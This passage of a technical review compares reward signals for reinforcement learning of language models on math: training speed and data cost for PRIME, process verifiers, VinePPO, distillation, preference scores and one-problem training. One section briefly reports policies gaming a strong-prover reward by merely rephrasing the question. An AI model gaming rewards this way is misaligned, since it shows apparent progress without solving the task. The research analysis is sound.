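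Comparisons between two rewards are safer, because both runs start from the same model and benefit from the same elicitation. This applies to most of the evidence on step scores, which comes from Qwen models. But a benchmark that is easy to improve on with any reward can hide differences between rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers came within 5 points of rewarding correct ones on MATH-500, but rewarding correct answers was clearly better on the 2025 AIME. A small gap between two rewards on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that they would teach a model equally well.

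## How quickly each reward raises accuracy

Researchers can measure a reward's speed in training steps, rollouts or hours of computing. Training steps show how much the policy learns from each batch but ignore the cost of scoring it. Rollouts come closer to the cost, provided the count includes solutions that the trainer generates only to compute the reward. Hours cover everything, although they also depend on the hardware and software. The conversion between steps and hours is simple:

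$$\text{speed-up in hours}=\frac{\text{speed-up in training steps}}{\text{relative time per training step}}$$

A reward that halves the number of training steps but triples the time for each one makes training take 1.5 times as long.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, report the speed of their method, PRIME, in both training steps and GPU hours. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the data and settings of an earlier project, DeepScaleR. PRIME took 330 steps to match the training accuracy that DeepScaleR reached in 1,040, a 3.2-fold speed-up. In GPU hours, the speed-up was only about 1.3-fold (447 against roughly 600), on slightly different chips. On the 2024 AIME, PRIME's policy scored 32.1%, below DeepScaleR's 33.9%.

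The number of weight updates per training step can also vary. In another run by Cui and colleagues, 800 training steps included 3,200 weight updates because the program split each batch of rollouts into four.

Measuring how quickly a reward raises accuracy requires frequent tests, because a score at the end of a run doesn't show when the policy reached it. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) therefore tested its policies every 10 training steps over the first 100.

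### Why exact match starts slowly on hard problems

Let p be the policy's chance of solving a problem and N the average number of rollouts up to and including the first success. The policy always uses one rollout, and with probability 1 − p that rollout fails and the policy needs another N on average. This gives N = 1 + (1 − p)N, so N = 1/p. Until the first success, all rollouts in a group get the same reward, so the problem has no effect on the weights. The first success can also take much longer than average. At p = 1%, N is 100, but the policy has a 37% chance of no success after 100 rollouts.

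Information theory describes the same difficulty in another way. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average information in one right-or-wrong verdict is at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of success | Average rollouts to first success | Maximum bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 |
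| 1% | 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

At p = 1%, a verdict of "right" carries 6.6 bits of information but comes only once in a hundred rollouts. The other 99 verdicts are "wrong" and carry 0.014 bits each, because that result was almost certain in advance.

A small model shows what this does to a learning curve. Suppose a single number θ controls the success rate on one problem, with p = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With an exact-match reward and no division by the standard deviation, the average update to θ is proportional to p(1 − p). A change in θ then changes p by another factor of p(1 − p), so

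$$\frac{dp}{dt}\;\propto\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

Under this equation, p takes about seven times as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, which cuts the ratio to 2.7. A real policy can improve faster, because progress on easier problems also raises p.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) derives a similar curve for a simplified control task with no language model. Learning is exponentially fast when the agent is close to its target and slows greatly when it is far away and rarely receives an informative reward. The paper attributes the slowdown to how rarely the agent receives these rewards, not to the fact that they arrive only at the end. If the same holds for mathematics, step scores should speed up training most on problems that the policy almost never solves.

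### Where extra information can come from

Right-or-wrong labels on each step of a ten-step solution could carry up to 10 bits, and they could distinguish between solutions that all end in wrong answers. But this bound limits only how much information the labels can carry, and doesn't show that they are accurate. A fair coin toss carries one bit, 12 times as much as an exact-match verdict at p = 1%, but it provides no information about the solution.

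How quickly a reward raises accuracy depends on where its extra information comes from. A scorer trained on human step labels adds the labelers' knowledge. A scorer trained only on right-or-wrong labels has no information about the problems beyond those labels and its own pretraining, though it can reuse old labels and spread credit over a solution's tokens. Developers can also generate extra rollouts to get more right-or-wrong labels, or use the judgments of a model that has already been through training.

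### PRIME

PRIME gets its token rewards from verdicts on whole solutions. Alongside the policy, it trains a second language model, φ, and gives each token the reward

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid\text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid\text{text so far})}$$

This is the log-ratio that DPO uses as its score, applied to one token at a time. With the paper's β of 0.05, a token gets a reward of 0.035 if its probability under φ is twice its probability under the reference model. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and PRIME trains φ so that this score predicts the exact-match verdict, which requires no step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had already tested reward models of this kind for choosing among finished solutions, and found that additional training on step labels did not improve them further.

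φ starts as a copy of the reference model, so every token reward is initially zero. After each batch, the program checks the answers and uses the results to update φ. It then computes the token-reward and exact-match parts of the advantage separately and adds them. In the token-reward part, each token gets credit for its own reward and those of all later tokens.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 examples, then trained it on mathematics and programming problems with four rollouts per problem. The baseline used only the right-or-wrong check for mathematics and the share of tests passed for programming. Both runs used RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

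PRIME reached the baseline's final training reward in 40% of the training steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), almost entirely because of the 151 seconds spent updating φ, so PRIME reached that reward about twice as fast in wall-clock time. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks and the baseline averaged 36.9%.

These speed-ups are in the reward on training problems, and the speed-up on benchmarks is smaller. The baseline averaged 42.4% on the five mathematics benchmarks after 240 training steps. PRIME averaged 40.9% after 80 steps, 40.7% after 160 and 45.7% after 240. Linear interpolation between its last two scores suggests that PRIME reached 42.4% at about step 190, a speed-up of 1.3. PRIME's longer training steps would cancel this gain. The estimate is rough because the AIME score alone moved by two problems between checkpoints, but leaving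 out the AIME raises the speed-up only to 1.4.

PRIME's higher accuracy is better supported than its speed. In a longer comparison, it still led by 3.7 points after 800 training steps. It also raised accuracy with other algorithms, though by less than with RLOO. After 240 steps, the gain was 1.7 points with GRPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE (a simpler algorithm without a group average) and 3.6 with PPO.

The reward model has to keep learning. When Cui and colleagues froze one trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples, at first it ranked correct solutions above wrong ones well, but it got steadily worse as the policy changed. Reward models that kept training became more accurate. A larger reward model didn't help. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%, so using the smallest one probably saves time.

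### Process advantage verifiers

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a step should be rewarded for how much it changes the chance of success, more than for whether it is mathematically correct. If the chance of reaching the right answer is 30% before a step and 55% after it, the step earns +0.25. A step that leaves the chance unchanged earns nothing, even in a solution that was already likely to succeed.

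The chance of reaching a correct answer depends on the model that finishes the solution, called the prover. Using the policy itself as the prover gives, on average, the same update as the outcome reward alone. A very weak prover fails from any step and a very strong one succeeds from any step, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad ones.

How much a step changes a prover's chance of success depends on the prover's strength. For example, a prover that takes the best of four attempts has a chance of success equal to its pass@4. A step that raises the chance for one attempt from 5% to 10% raises this prover's chance from 18.5% to 34.4%, a gain about three times as large. A step that raises the chance for one attempt from 90% to 95% changes this prover's chance by less than 0.01 percentage points.

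Running a prover during training would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model, called a process advantage verifier, to predict the prover's chances of success. They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, adding the predicted progress to the outcome reward with a weight of 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, though they soon surpassed it.

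Training with step rewards as well as the outcome reward reached the same test accuracy as the outcome reward alone in five to six times fewer training steps. Final accuracy was more than 7 points higher for both models, and 11 and 15 points above their accuracy before reinforcement learning. The policies also solved some problems that the fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, which suggests that the step rewards helped them find new solutions.

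The sixfold speed-up doesn't include the computation needed to build the verifier. For each starting policy, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated the chance of success from each with 20 completions, or about 6 million completions in total. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller policy had 10,000 training steps with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions. Counting every generated solution, the method was far slower than the outcome reward. This comparison is somewhat unfavorable to the method, since a completion is shorter than a full solution and one verifier can be used in many runs. But a trainer who needs only one policy would have to generate all the verifier's completions for that policy alone.

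Rewarding the prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, worked badly when the prover was strong. The policies learned only to rephrase the question, which earned a high reward because a strong prover could solve the problem from the rephrased version.

### VinePPO

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that PPO's value model, which is meant to predict the chance of reaching the right answer from any point in a solution, was barely better than guessing at comparing alternative next steps. Their method, also called VinePPO, replaces the value model with estimates from the policy's own attempts during training. At the end of each step, it samples several continuations of the unfinished solution from the policy and calculates the share that reach the right answer. The step's advantage is the change in that share over the step.

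In one example, the policy has a 40% chance of solving a problem about complex numbers. Expanding the brackets correctly raises the chance to 100%, so that step gets an advantage of +0.6 and every other step gets 0.

VinePPO looks like the case that Setlur and colleagues dismiss, in which the policy is its own prover. They are right that the average update stays the same, so VinePPO's benefit has to come from reducing the noise around that average. It no longer rewards every step of a lucky solution or punishes every step of an unlucky one. Less noise can speed up training considerably, but it adds no information beyond what the policy and the answer key already contain.

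Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on MATH and GSM8K. They compared VinePPO with a carefully tuned PPO and with several methods that give every token the same credit, including GRPO and RLOO. Each method got 64 training rollouts per problem, and VinePPO had the highest test accuracy. The 64 rollouts don't include the continuations that VinePPO uses only for estimation. Generating three continuations from each of ten points in a solution would add about 16 solutions' worth of text per training rollout.

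Training time is therefore the fairest measure here, and VinePPO passed the other methods' best accuracy in up to 3.0 times less time. In an early version of the abstract, Kazemnejad and colleagues also reported up to nine times fewer weight updates. If both figures come from the same run, each VinePPO update took about three times as long as an update in the method it was compared with.

Cui and colleagues later reran VinePPO to compare it with PRIME on RhoMath, training both for the same number of steps. The table gives each method's accuracy on MATH-500.

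| Training steps | VinePPO | Hours | PRIME | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.7% | 2.23 | 16.4% | 0.22 |
| 48 | 17.2% | 7.23 | 17.5% | 0.60 |
| 96 | 18.4% | 13.94 | 18.8% | 1.22 |

The two methods raise accuracy at nearly the same rate per training step, and the gaps of less than a point are well within the noise of a 500-problem test. Per hour, PRIME is about 11 times as fast. A rival group ran this comparison, and a better implementation of VinePPO might generate its continuations faster. Still, tuning alone can't explain the gap in time, because VinePPO has to generate many continuations, while PRIME only processes the solutions it already has.

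### A teacher that scores every token

If a stronger model is available, it can judge every token the policy writes. In on-policy distillation, the policy (the student) writes a solution, and the stronger model (the teacher) computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's reward is

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid\text{text so far})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\text{text so far})}$$

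where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the student. A token to which the teacher gives 60% and the student 30% gets +0.69. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student 40%, it gets −1.39. The teacher only has to read the solution, which is much faster than writing one. But nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, used a gate to combine the teacher's rewards with the answer check. The gate keeps only the teacher's positive rewards in right solutions and only the negative ones in wrong solutions, setting the rest to zero. The check therefore determines the direction of every update, and the teacher's reward determines its size. Throughout training, the teacher and the check conflicted on 40% to 50% of the tokens, which the gate removed. The teacher was probably right in many of those conflicts,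 since a wrong solution can contain plenty of good steps.

The student model was Qwen3-4B, trained with its thinking mode off on the 17,000 DAPO problems. The teacher was the same model after a GRPO run on other problems. The table shows results averaged over six benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 42.0% |
| Exact match with GRPO | 44.8% |
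| Distillation | 48.4% |
| Distillation with the gate, using GRPO's advantages | 49.4% |
| Teacher | 50.4% |

Distillation raised final accuracy by 6.4 points and exact match raised it by 2.8, but these gains don't show how quickly accuracy rose. They also leave out the GRPO run that produced the teacher, and distillation was partly recovering what that run had learned. The method in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* also relies on earlier training that its gains leave out. In a run similar to the distillation one, with the same pair of models, the student's responses grew from about 1,600 tokens to over 6,700, which makes later training steps much slower.

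Simply combining distillation with GRPO didn't help. In that run, the mixture averaged 47.7% and distillation alone 47.8%, while a simpler version of the gate reached 49.1%. Reversing the gate, so that it kept the tokens it should have removed, lowered the average to 44.6%. With a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, distillation raised the average from 17.3% to 20.9% and gated distillation raised it to 22.8%, far below the teacher's 30.9%. Distillation is therefore a fast way to approach an existing teacher's accuracy, at least when the two models are alike, but the strongest model must still be trained without a teacher.

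### Preference scores

Matched learning curves for a preference reward model and exact match are hard to find. The best substitute is the average rate of improvement over each of the matched runs by Yin and colleagues. Training the 4-billion-parameter policy with exact match raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks by 7.4 points in 2.6 hours, or 2.8 points per hour. Training it with the preference score raised that average by 6.1 points in 3.0 hours, or 2.0 points per hour.

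The preference score therefore raised accuracy about 30% more slowly per hour on this policy, even without counting the time spent training the reward model. The end points don't show which reward was ahead in the first few training steps. A preference score gives a signal on problems that the policy always fails, so it could plausibly lead early and fall behind later, but these two runs can't confirm this.

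### Separating the rate from the ceiling

One reward's speed-up over another is well defined only at accuracies that both can reach. At higher accuracies the speed-up is infinite, because only one reward gets there. A long run is better described by two numbers, one for how fast accuracy rises and one for where it levels off.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitting S-shaped curves to training runs that took more than 400,000 GPU hours in total. If R₀ is the accuracy before training and C the compute spent so far, the curve is

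$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. They found that different training recipes can have different ceilings, but that many popular choices, such as how to normalise the advantages or order the problems, mainly change the efficiency. In a run that lasted 100,000 GPU hours, curves fitted to the early part also predicted the later part. They didn't vary the kind of reward, so their results don't show which rewards have higher ceilings.

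The same distinction applies to the earlier results. Random errors in an answer check mostly slow the rise in accuracy, while errors that the policy can trigger lower the highest accuracy it reaches. When Cui and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning stage and trained the base model directly with PRIME, the policy overtook Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model within 32 training steps, but it had largely stopped improving after about 50.

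Short runs with a fixed budget mix the two quantities. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions and tested each in a 500-step GRPO run on GSM8K, on top of three basic rewards for format and correctness. The best combination raised the F1 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.609 to 0.795. Its accuracy was 66.0%, below the 78.9% that Fan and colleagues had measured for the same model before any training. The runs used a compressed version of the model and a strict answer format, so much of the gain probably reflects how quickly each reward taught the format. Ahmadi and colleagues also ranked the rewards on the test problems, which inflates the scores of the top-ranked rewards.

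### Measured speeds

Only figures with the same letter in the table can be compared directly, because they come from the same experiment. Models, baselines and stopping points differ between experiments, even when the unit is the same. A speed-up below 1 means the method was slower than its baseline.

| Experiment | Method and baseline | Starting model | Speed-up | Unit | Accuracy, method against baseline |
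|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PRIME, exact match | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | 2.5 | Training steps to the same training reward | 41.0% against 36.9%, seven benchmarks |
| A | PRIME, exact match | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | About 2 | Hours to the same training reward | As above |
| A | PRIME, exact match | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | About 1.3 | Training steps to the same benchmark average | 45.7% against 42.4%, five mathematics benchmarks |
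| B | PRIME, DeepScaleR | DeepSeek, 1.5B | 3.2 | Training steps to similar training accuracy | 32.1% against 33.9%, AIME 2024 |
| B | PRIME, DeepScaleR | DeepSeek, 1.5B | About 1.3 | GPU hours | As above |
| C | Process advantage verifier, outcome reward | Gemma, 2B and 9B | 5 to 6 | Training steps, without the cost of the verifier | More than 7 points higher, MATH |
| D | VinePPO, PPO and others | DeepSeekMath-7B and RhoMath-1.1B | Up to 3.0 | Hours to the baseline's best accuracy | Higher, MATH and GSM8K |
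| E | PRIME, VinePPO | RhoMath-1.1B | About 11 | Hours for 96 training steps | 18.8% against 18.4%, MATH-500 |
| F | Preference score, exact match | Qwen3-4B-Base | About 0.7 | Accuracy gained per hour, without the cost of the reward model | 44.5% against 45.8%, four benchmarks |
| G | Distillation, exact match | Qwen3-4B | Not measured | None | 48.4% against 44.8%, six benchmarks |

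## How much data each reward needs

The policy trains on problems, and some rewards also require the answers to those problems. A learned reward also needs its own training data, such as preference pairs, right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions, or labels on individual steps.

Exact match needs only problems and answers. A preference reward model doesn't need the answers, but its developers must collect preference pairs before the policy starts training. Other researchers can then reuse the model, as Yin and colleagues did with Skywork's.

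The number of problems varies widely. *LIMR* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) lists six open reinforcement learning projects that trained on between 8,523 and 150,000 problems.

### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem with an exact-match reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, produced the same accuracy. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

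The method reduces the number of reference answers needed but not the amount of computation. Each batch contains 128 copies of the problem, and the policy generates eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 per step. A run of 2,000 steps produces about 2 million rollouts, well over a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Another of their problems is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The starting model could usually do everything except the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048. The root is about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8. The policy reached 74.8% on MATH-500 when trained with 12.8 and 73.4% with 12.7, so correcting the key made little difference. When the key was 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the policy learned to give that answer and reached only 57.0%.

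The policy solved its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, yet its test accuracy kept rising. With the geometry problem, its average score on the six benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The policy may have kept improving partly because it still made occasional mistakes. At a success rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a mistake, so a batch of 128 copies of the problem has about 10 groups with both right and wrong answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues also gave the policy a small bonus for varying its choice of tokens (an entropy bonus), without which it improved little after about step 150.

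By the end of training, the policy's solutions to the sail problem mixed correct calculations with multilingual gibberish, but its solutions to test problems were still readable.

### How much of the gain is new ability

The result is weaker on other models. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks when the sail problem is the only training problem.

| Starting model | Before training | 1 problem | 4 problems | 1,209 problems |
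|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 19.8% |

Training on one problem produced 95% and 87% of the gain from training on 1,209 problems for the two Qwen2.5-Math models, and between 59% and 65% for the other three models. The Qwen2.5-Math models also improve most readily with random rewards, so much of their gain probably comes from abilities they already had.

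Other tests by Wang, Yang and colleagues support this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem, and it reached 65.4% on MATH-500 when they rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, and 72.8% when they rewarded only correct answers. Format therefore accounts for about 80% of the gain. The entropy bonus alone, with no reward, raised the model to 63.4% in 20 steps. Without training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% when its prompt included the sail problem and a solution the model had written. Training on the problem raised it to 79.2%.

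The choice of a single training problem matters less than one might expect. Wang, Yang and colleagues ranked candidates by how much the policy's accuracy on each varied during training on all 1,209 problems, which required the answers to all of them. They tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 raised MATH-500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points, including some with low rankings. The other two had a wrong answer key or were too hard for the policy. Since a format reward gains about 29 points, several of the 12 may have taught the policy little beyond format.

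*Mirage or Method?* found that training on one problem worked only when the model was already strong in that domain. Models quickly learned a single logic puzzle and got better at puzzles of the same type, but not at other types.

A single problem also provides less information as the policy masters it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) compared training runs on the same problem, one using exact match and the other using a teacher that scores every token. The teacher produced more than twice the gain, even when both runs generated the same number of tokens. The teacher can still correct individual tokens when every answer is right.

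### Choosing a useful subset

Li, Zou and Liu looked for the most useful problems in a larger set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and recorded the reward for each problem in every pass through the data. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average:

$$s_i=1-\frac{\sum_k (r_i^k-\bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1-\bar r^k)^2}$$

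Here r_i^k is the reward for problem i in pass k, and r̄^k is the average reward over all problems in that pass. If the average is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in three passes, a problem with rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.98. A problem that the policy solves every time from the start scores 0. Selecting only problems that scored above 0.6 left 1,389 problems.

| Training problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC |
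|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 16.7% | 52.5% |
| All 8,523 | 76.6% | 32.5% | 61.9% |
| 1,389 at random | 66.0% | 25.8% | 56.3% |
| 1,389 chosen by score | 78.0% | 32.5% | 63.8% |

The chosen subset did as well as the full set. Its 12-point lead over the random subset on MATH-500 is less convincing, because the random subset scored a surprisingly low 66.0%. Wang, Yang and colleagues got 76.0% from the same starting model with only 16 random problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain the lower score on its own. The difference between the two results may come from the training settings or from chance.

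Selecting a subset doesn't reduce the number of answer keys needed either, because the scores used to select it come from a run on all 8,523 problems. It saves computing only if someone uses the subset for further runs.

### Repeating problems or adding new ones

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repeating training problems on Qwen2.5 models. They fixed the total number of problem visits and varied the number of different problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss of accuracy on new problems, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. If the same limits apply to a budget of 10,000 visits, 400 problems seen 25 times each would do about as well as 10,000 seen once, while 100 problems would be too few.

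In the one-problem experiment, the policy overfit only after seeing the sail problem about 180,000 times, and even then its test accuracy stayed high. The entropy bonus may have helped. The gain also depended heavily on format, which a policy can learn from almost any problem.

Tan and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy as training data increased. If L is the share of test problems that the policy gets wrong and D is the amount of data, then

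$$\log L=-k\log D+E$$

where k and E are constants for each model. With an invented k of 0.1, doubling the data removes about 7% of the remaining errors, and ten times the data removes about 21%. The fitted k was larger for larger models, but it grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In these runs more data also meant more updates, so the curve doesn't separate the value of new problems from that of longer training. The repetition test suggests that longer training accounts for most of the effect.

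Studies from 2026 mostly found that new problems add less than one might expect. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 25,000 and 81,000 real programming problems and found that accuracy levelled off early and the larger set helped little. In 300-step runs on generated counting problems, *Learning from Less* (2026) found that small sets of mixed difficulty beat large uniform ones and were up to five times as sample-efficient. Repeating examples also helps in supervised fine-tuning. At a fixed number of updates, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) got better results from more passes over fewer examples, though the gains shrank after about 32 to 64 passes.

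*CUA-Gym* (2026) found the opposite for agents that operate a computer. It trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. More tasks gave better results throughout training, and the run with 12,000 showed no sign of levelling off. The reason may be that computer tasks vary more than competition problems do.

### Buying answers for some of the problems

Problems are often easier to find than reliable answers. Training on majority votes needs no reference answers, but it tends to collapse on large problem sets. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this collapse to features that all the problems share.

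In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in which the training program could look up answers for 20% of the problems it drew from the DAPO set. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks after two passes through the data.

| Source of the rewards | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% | 15.6% |
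| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 26.3% |
| Answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% | 26.2% |
| Answers for the most misleading 20%, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% | 27.6% |
| CARE (20% answers, some votes, the rest dropped) | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% | 30.1% |
| Answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.1% |

Random answers were no better than votes alone, and training with them still collapsed. CARE, the paper's own method, kept training stable and achieved 85% to 100% of the gain from a full answer key.

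CARE chooses answers by how much they would change the update. For each group, it compares the advantages A that the true answer would give with the advantages Ã from the vote:

$$\text{gap}=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert$$

The gap is the Euclidean distance between the rollouts' advantages under the majority vote and under the true answer, so it is zero if the vote is right. Suppose four of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and two are right. The vote gives each wrong majority rollout +1 and each right rollout −1, while the true answer would give them −0.58 and +1.73, and the gap is 5.0. If four still agree but none of the eight is right, the gap falls to 2.8, because the true answer would give every rollout zero and so would only remove the vote's false signal.

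Computing the gap exactly requires the correct answer, so CARE predicts the gap with two small neural networks. They use the policy's internal state, the lengths of its solutions and the spread of its answers. The first network identifies the votes most likely to be right, and CARE trains on those without obtaining the correct answers. The second chooses which of the remaining problems to get correct answers for. CARE drops the rest, which is more than half of the problems.

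Dropping doubtful votes may matter as much as choosing the right problems to get answers for. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the policy on the random 20% alone, it did better than when they also used votes on the other problems. The random answers were therefore useful, but not enough to make up for wrong votes elsewhere. Choosing problems by the true gap but keeping all the other votes also did worse than CARE. The choice of problems still helped, since CARE did worse when the researchers picked at random among the problems with doubtful votes.

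The budget also covers 20% of problem visits, not 20% of problems, and training visited each of the 17,398 problems twice. That allows about 7,000 purchases, which could cover up to 40% of the problems if none repeated.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) reduces the work of choosing problems by estimating each one's difficulty from the policy's uncertainty in a single rollout, before anyone has supplied an answer.

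### Data for learned rewards

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. That is about 67 labels per problem, while an exact-match reward needs only one reference answer per problem. If each label took one minute and labelers earned $40 an hour, the labels would cost about $533,000.

Automatic labelling needs only final answers but takes a lot of computation. At eight completions per step, as Gao and colleagues used, 800,000 labels would take 6.4 million completions, close to the number Setlur and colleagues generated for one verifier.

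Preference datasets range from thousands of pairs to millions. HelpSteer3-Preference has a little over 40,000 human comparisons, and Skywork trained its reward models on 26 million pairs. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o can judge a pair for 0.1 to 0.4 cents. At that rate, labelling 26 million pairs would cost between $26,000 and $104,000.

A much smaller set can be enough when its labels come from an answer key. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write five solutions per problem, each with a different approach. They kept only problems with two or three right solutions, then used an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best right solution and the best wrong one to form a pair. This produced 1,293 pairs from 7,500 problems.

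Training on these pairs with DPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.2% to 52.4%. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.1% to 83.2%. These are the best results from five passes. The method used almost six answers for each pair, and the same 7,500 answers could have supplied exact-match rewards directly. The method also depended on the preference data used to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

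For a learned reward, the most useful curve would show how the policy's accuracy changes as the reward model gets more training data, but such curves are hard to find. Fan and colleagues plot their reward model's RewardBench score, which rises steadily up to 11 million tokens of web text, but they trained policies only with finished reward models. Large differences in RewardBench score led to only small differences between those policies, so the curve can't be used in place of policy accuracy.

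A reward model may also need fresh data as the policy changes, as Cui and colleagues' frozen model showed.

### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a research group has $20,000 for labelling and pays $40 an hour, which buys 500 hours. The times per item below are invented.

| Purchase | Time per item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Answer keys | 10 minutes | 3,000 answers |
| Preference pairs | 5 minutes | 6,000 pairs |
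| Step labels | 1 minute | 30,000 labels, or 3,000 solutions of ten steps |

The 3,000 answers are more than twice the number of problems in the LIMR subset, so they could be enough for a useful training run with an exact-match reward. The 6,000 pairs are about 15% of HelpSteer3-Preference, and the 30,000 step labels are about 4% of PRM800K. Either set might improve an existing reward model but would probably be too small to train a strong one from scratch.

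The group can also turn answers into other kinds of data. With 16 ten-step solutions per problem, 3,000 answers yield 480,000 automatic step labels, which take 3.8 million completions to produce. At Dokmeci and colleagues' rate, the same answers also yield about 500 pairs of right and wrong solutions. Getting answers from pairs or step labels is much harder, because a preferred solution can be wrong and the labelled solutions may all fail.

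For problems with short answers, the group should therefore buy answers first. If it already has them, for example from past competitions, step labels would add more. If the problems ask for proofs, it has to spend the money on preference pairs, grades or step labels.

### Data used with each reward

The amounts below are what researchers used, not the minimum needed. "Same answers" means the reward model learns from the answer key that the policy's training already requires.

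| Reward | Data for the policy | Data for the reward | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one problem | 1 problem with its answer, from a set of 1,209 | None | Wang, Yang and colleagues |
| Exact match, chosen subset | 1,389 problems, chosen using 8,523 answers | None | Li, Zou and Liu |
| Exact match, full set | 17,398 problems with answers | None | Wang, Lu and colleagues |
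| Exact match and some votes (CARE) | 17,398 problems, with answers for 20% of visits | Same answers | Wang, Lu and colleagues |
| Majority vote | 30 AIME problems without answers | None | Zuo and colleagues |
| Preference score, ready-made model | 5,000 problems without answers | 26 million pairs | Yin and colleagues for the problems, Skywork for the pairs |
| Preference score, web-trained model | GSM8K and MATH training problems without answers | 11 million tokens of text | Fan and colleagues |
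| DPO, with no reward during training | 1,293 pairs, from 7,500 problems with answers | Preference data for the model that picked the pairs | Dokmeci and colleagues |
| Step scores, human labels | About 8,000 problems | About 800,000 step labels | Cheng and colleagues for the problems, Lightman and colleagues for the labels |
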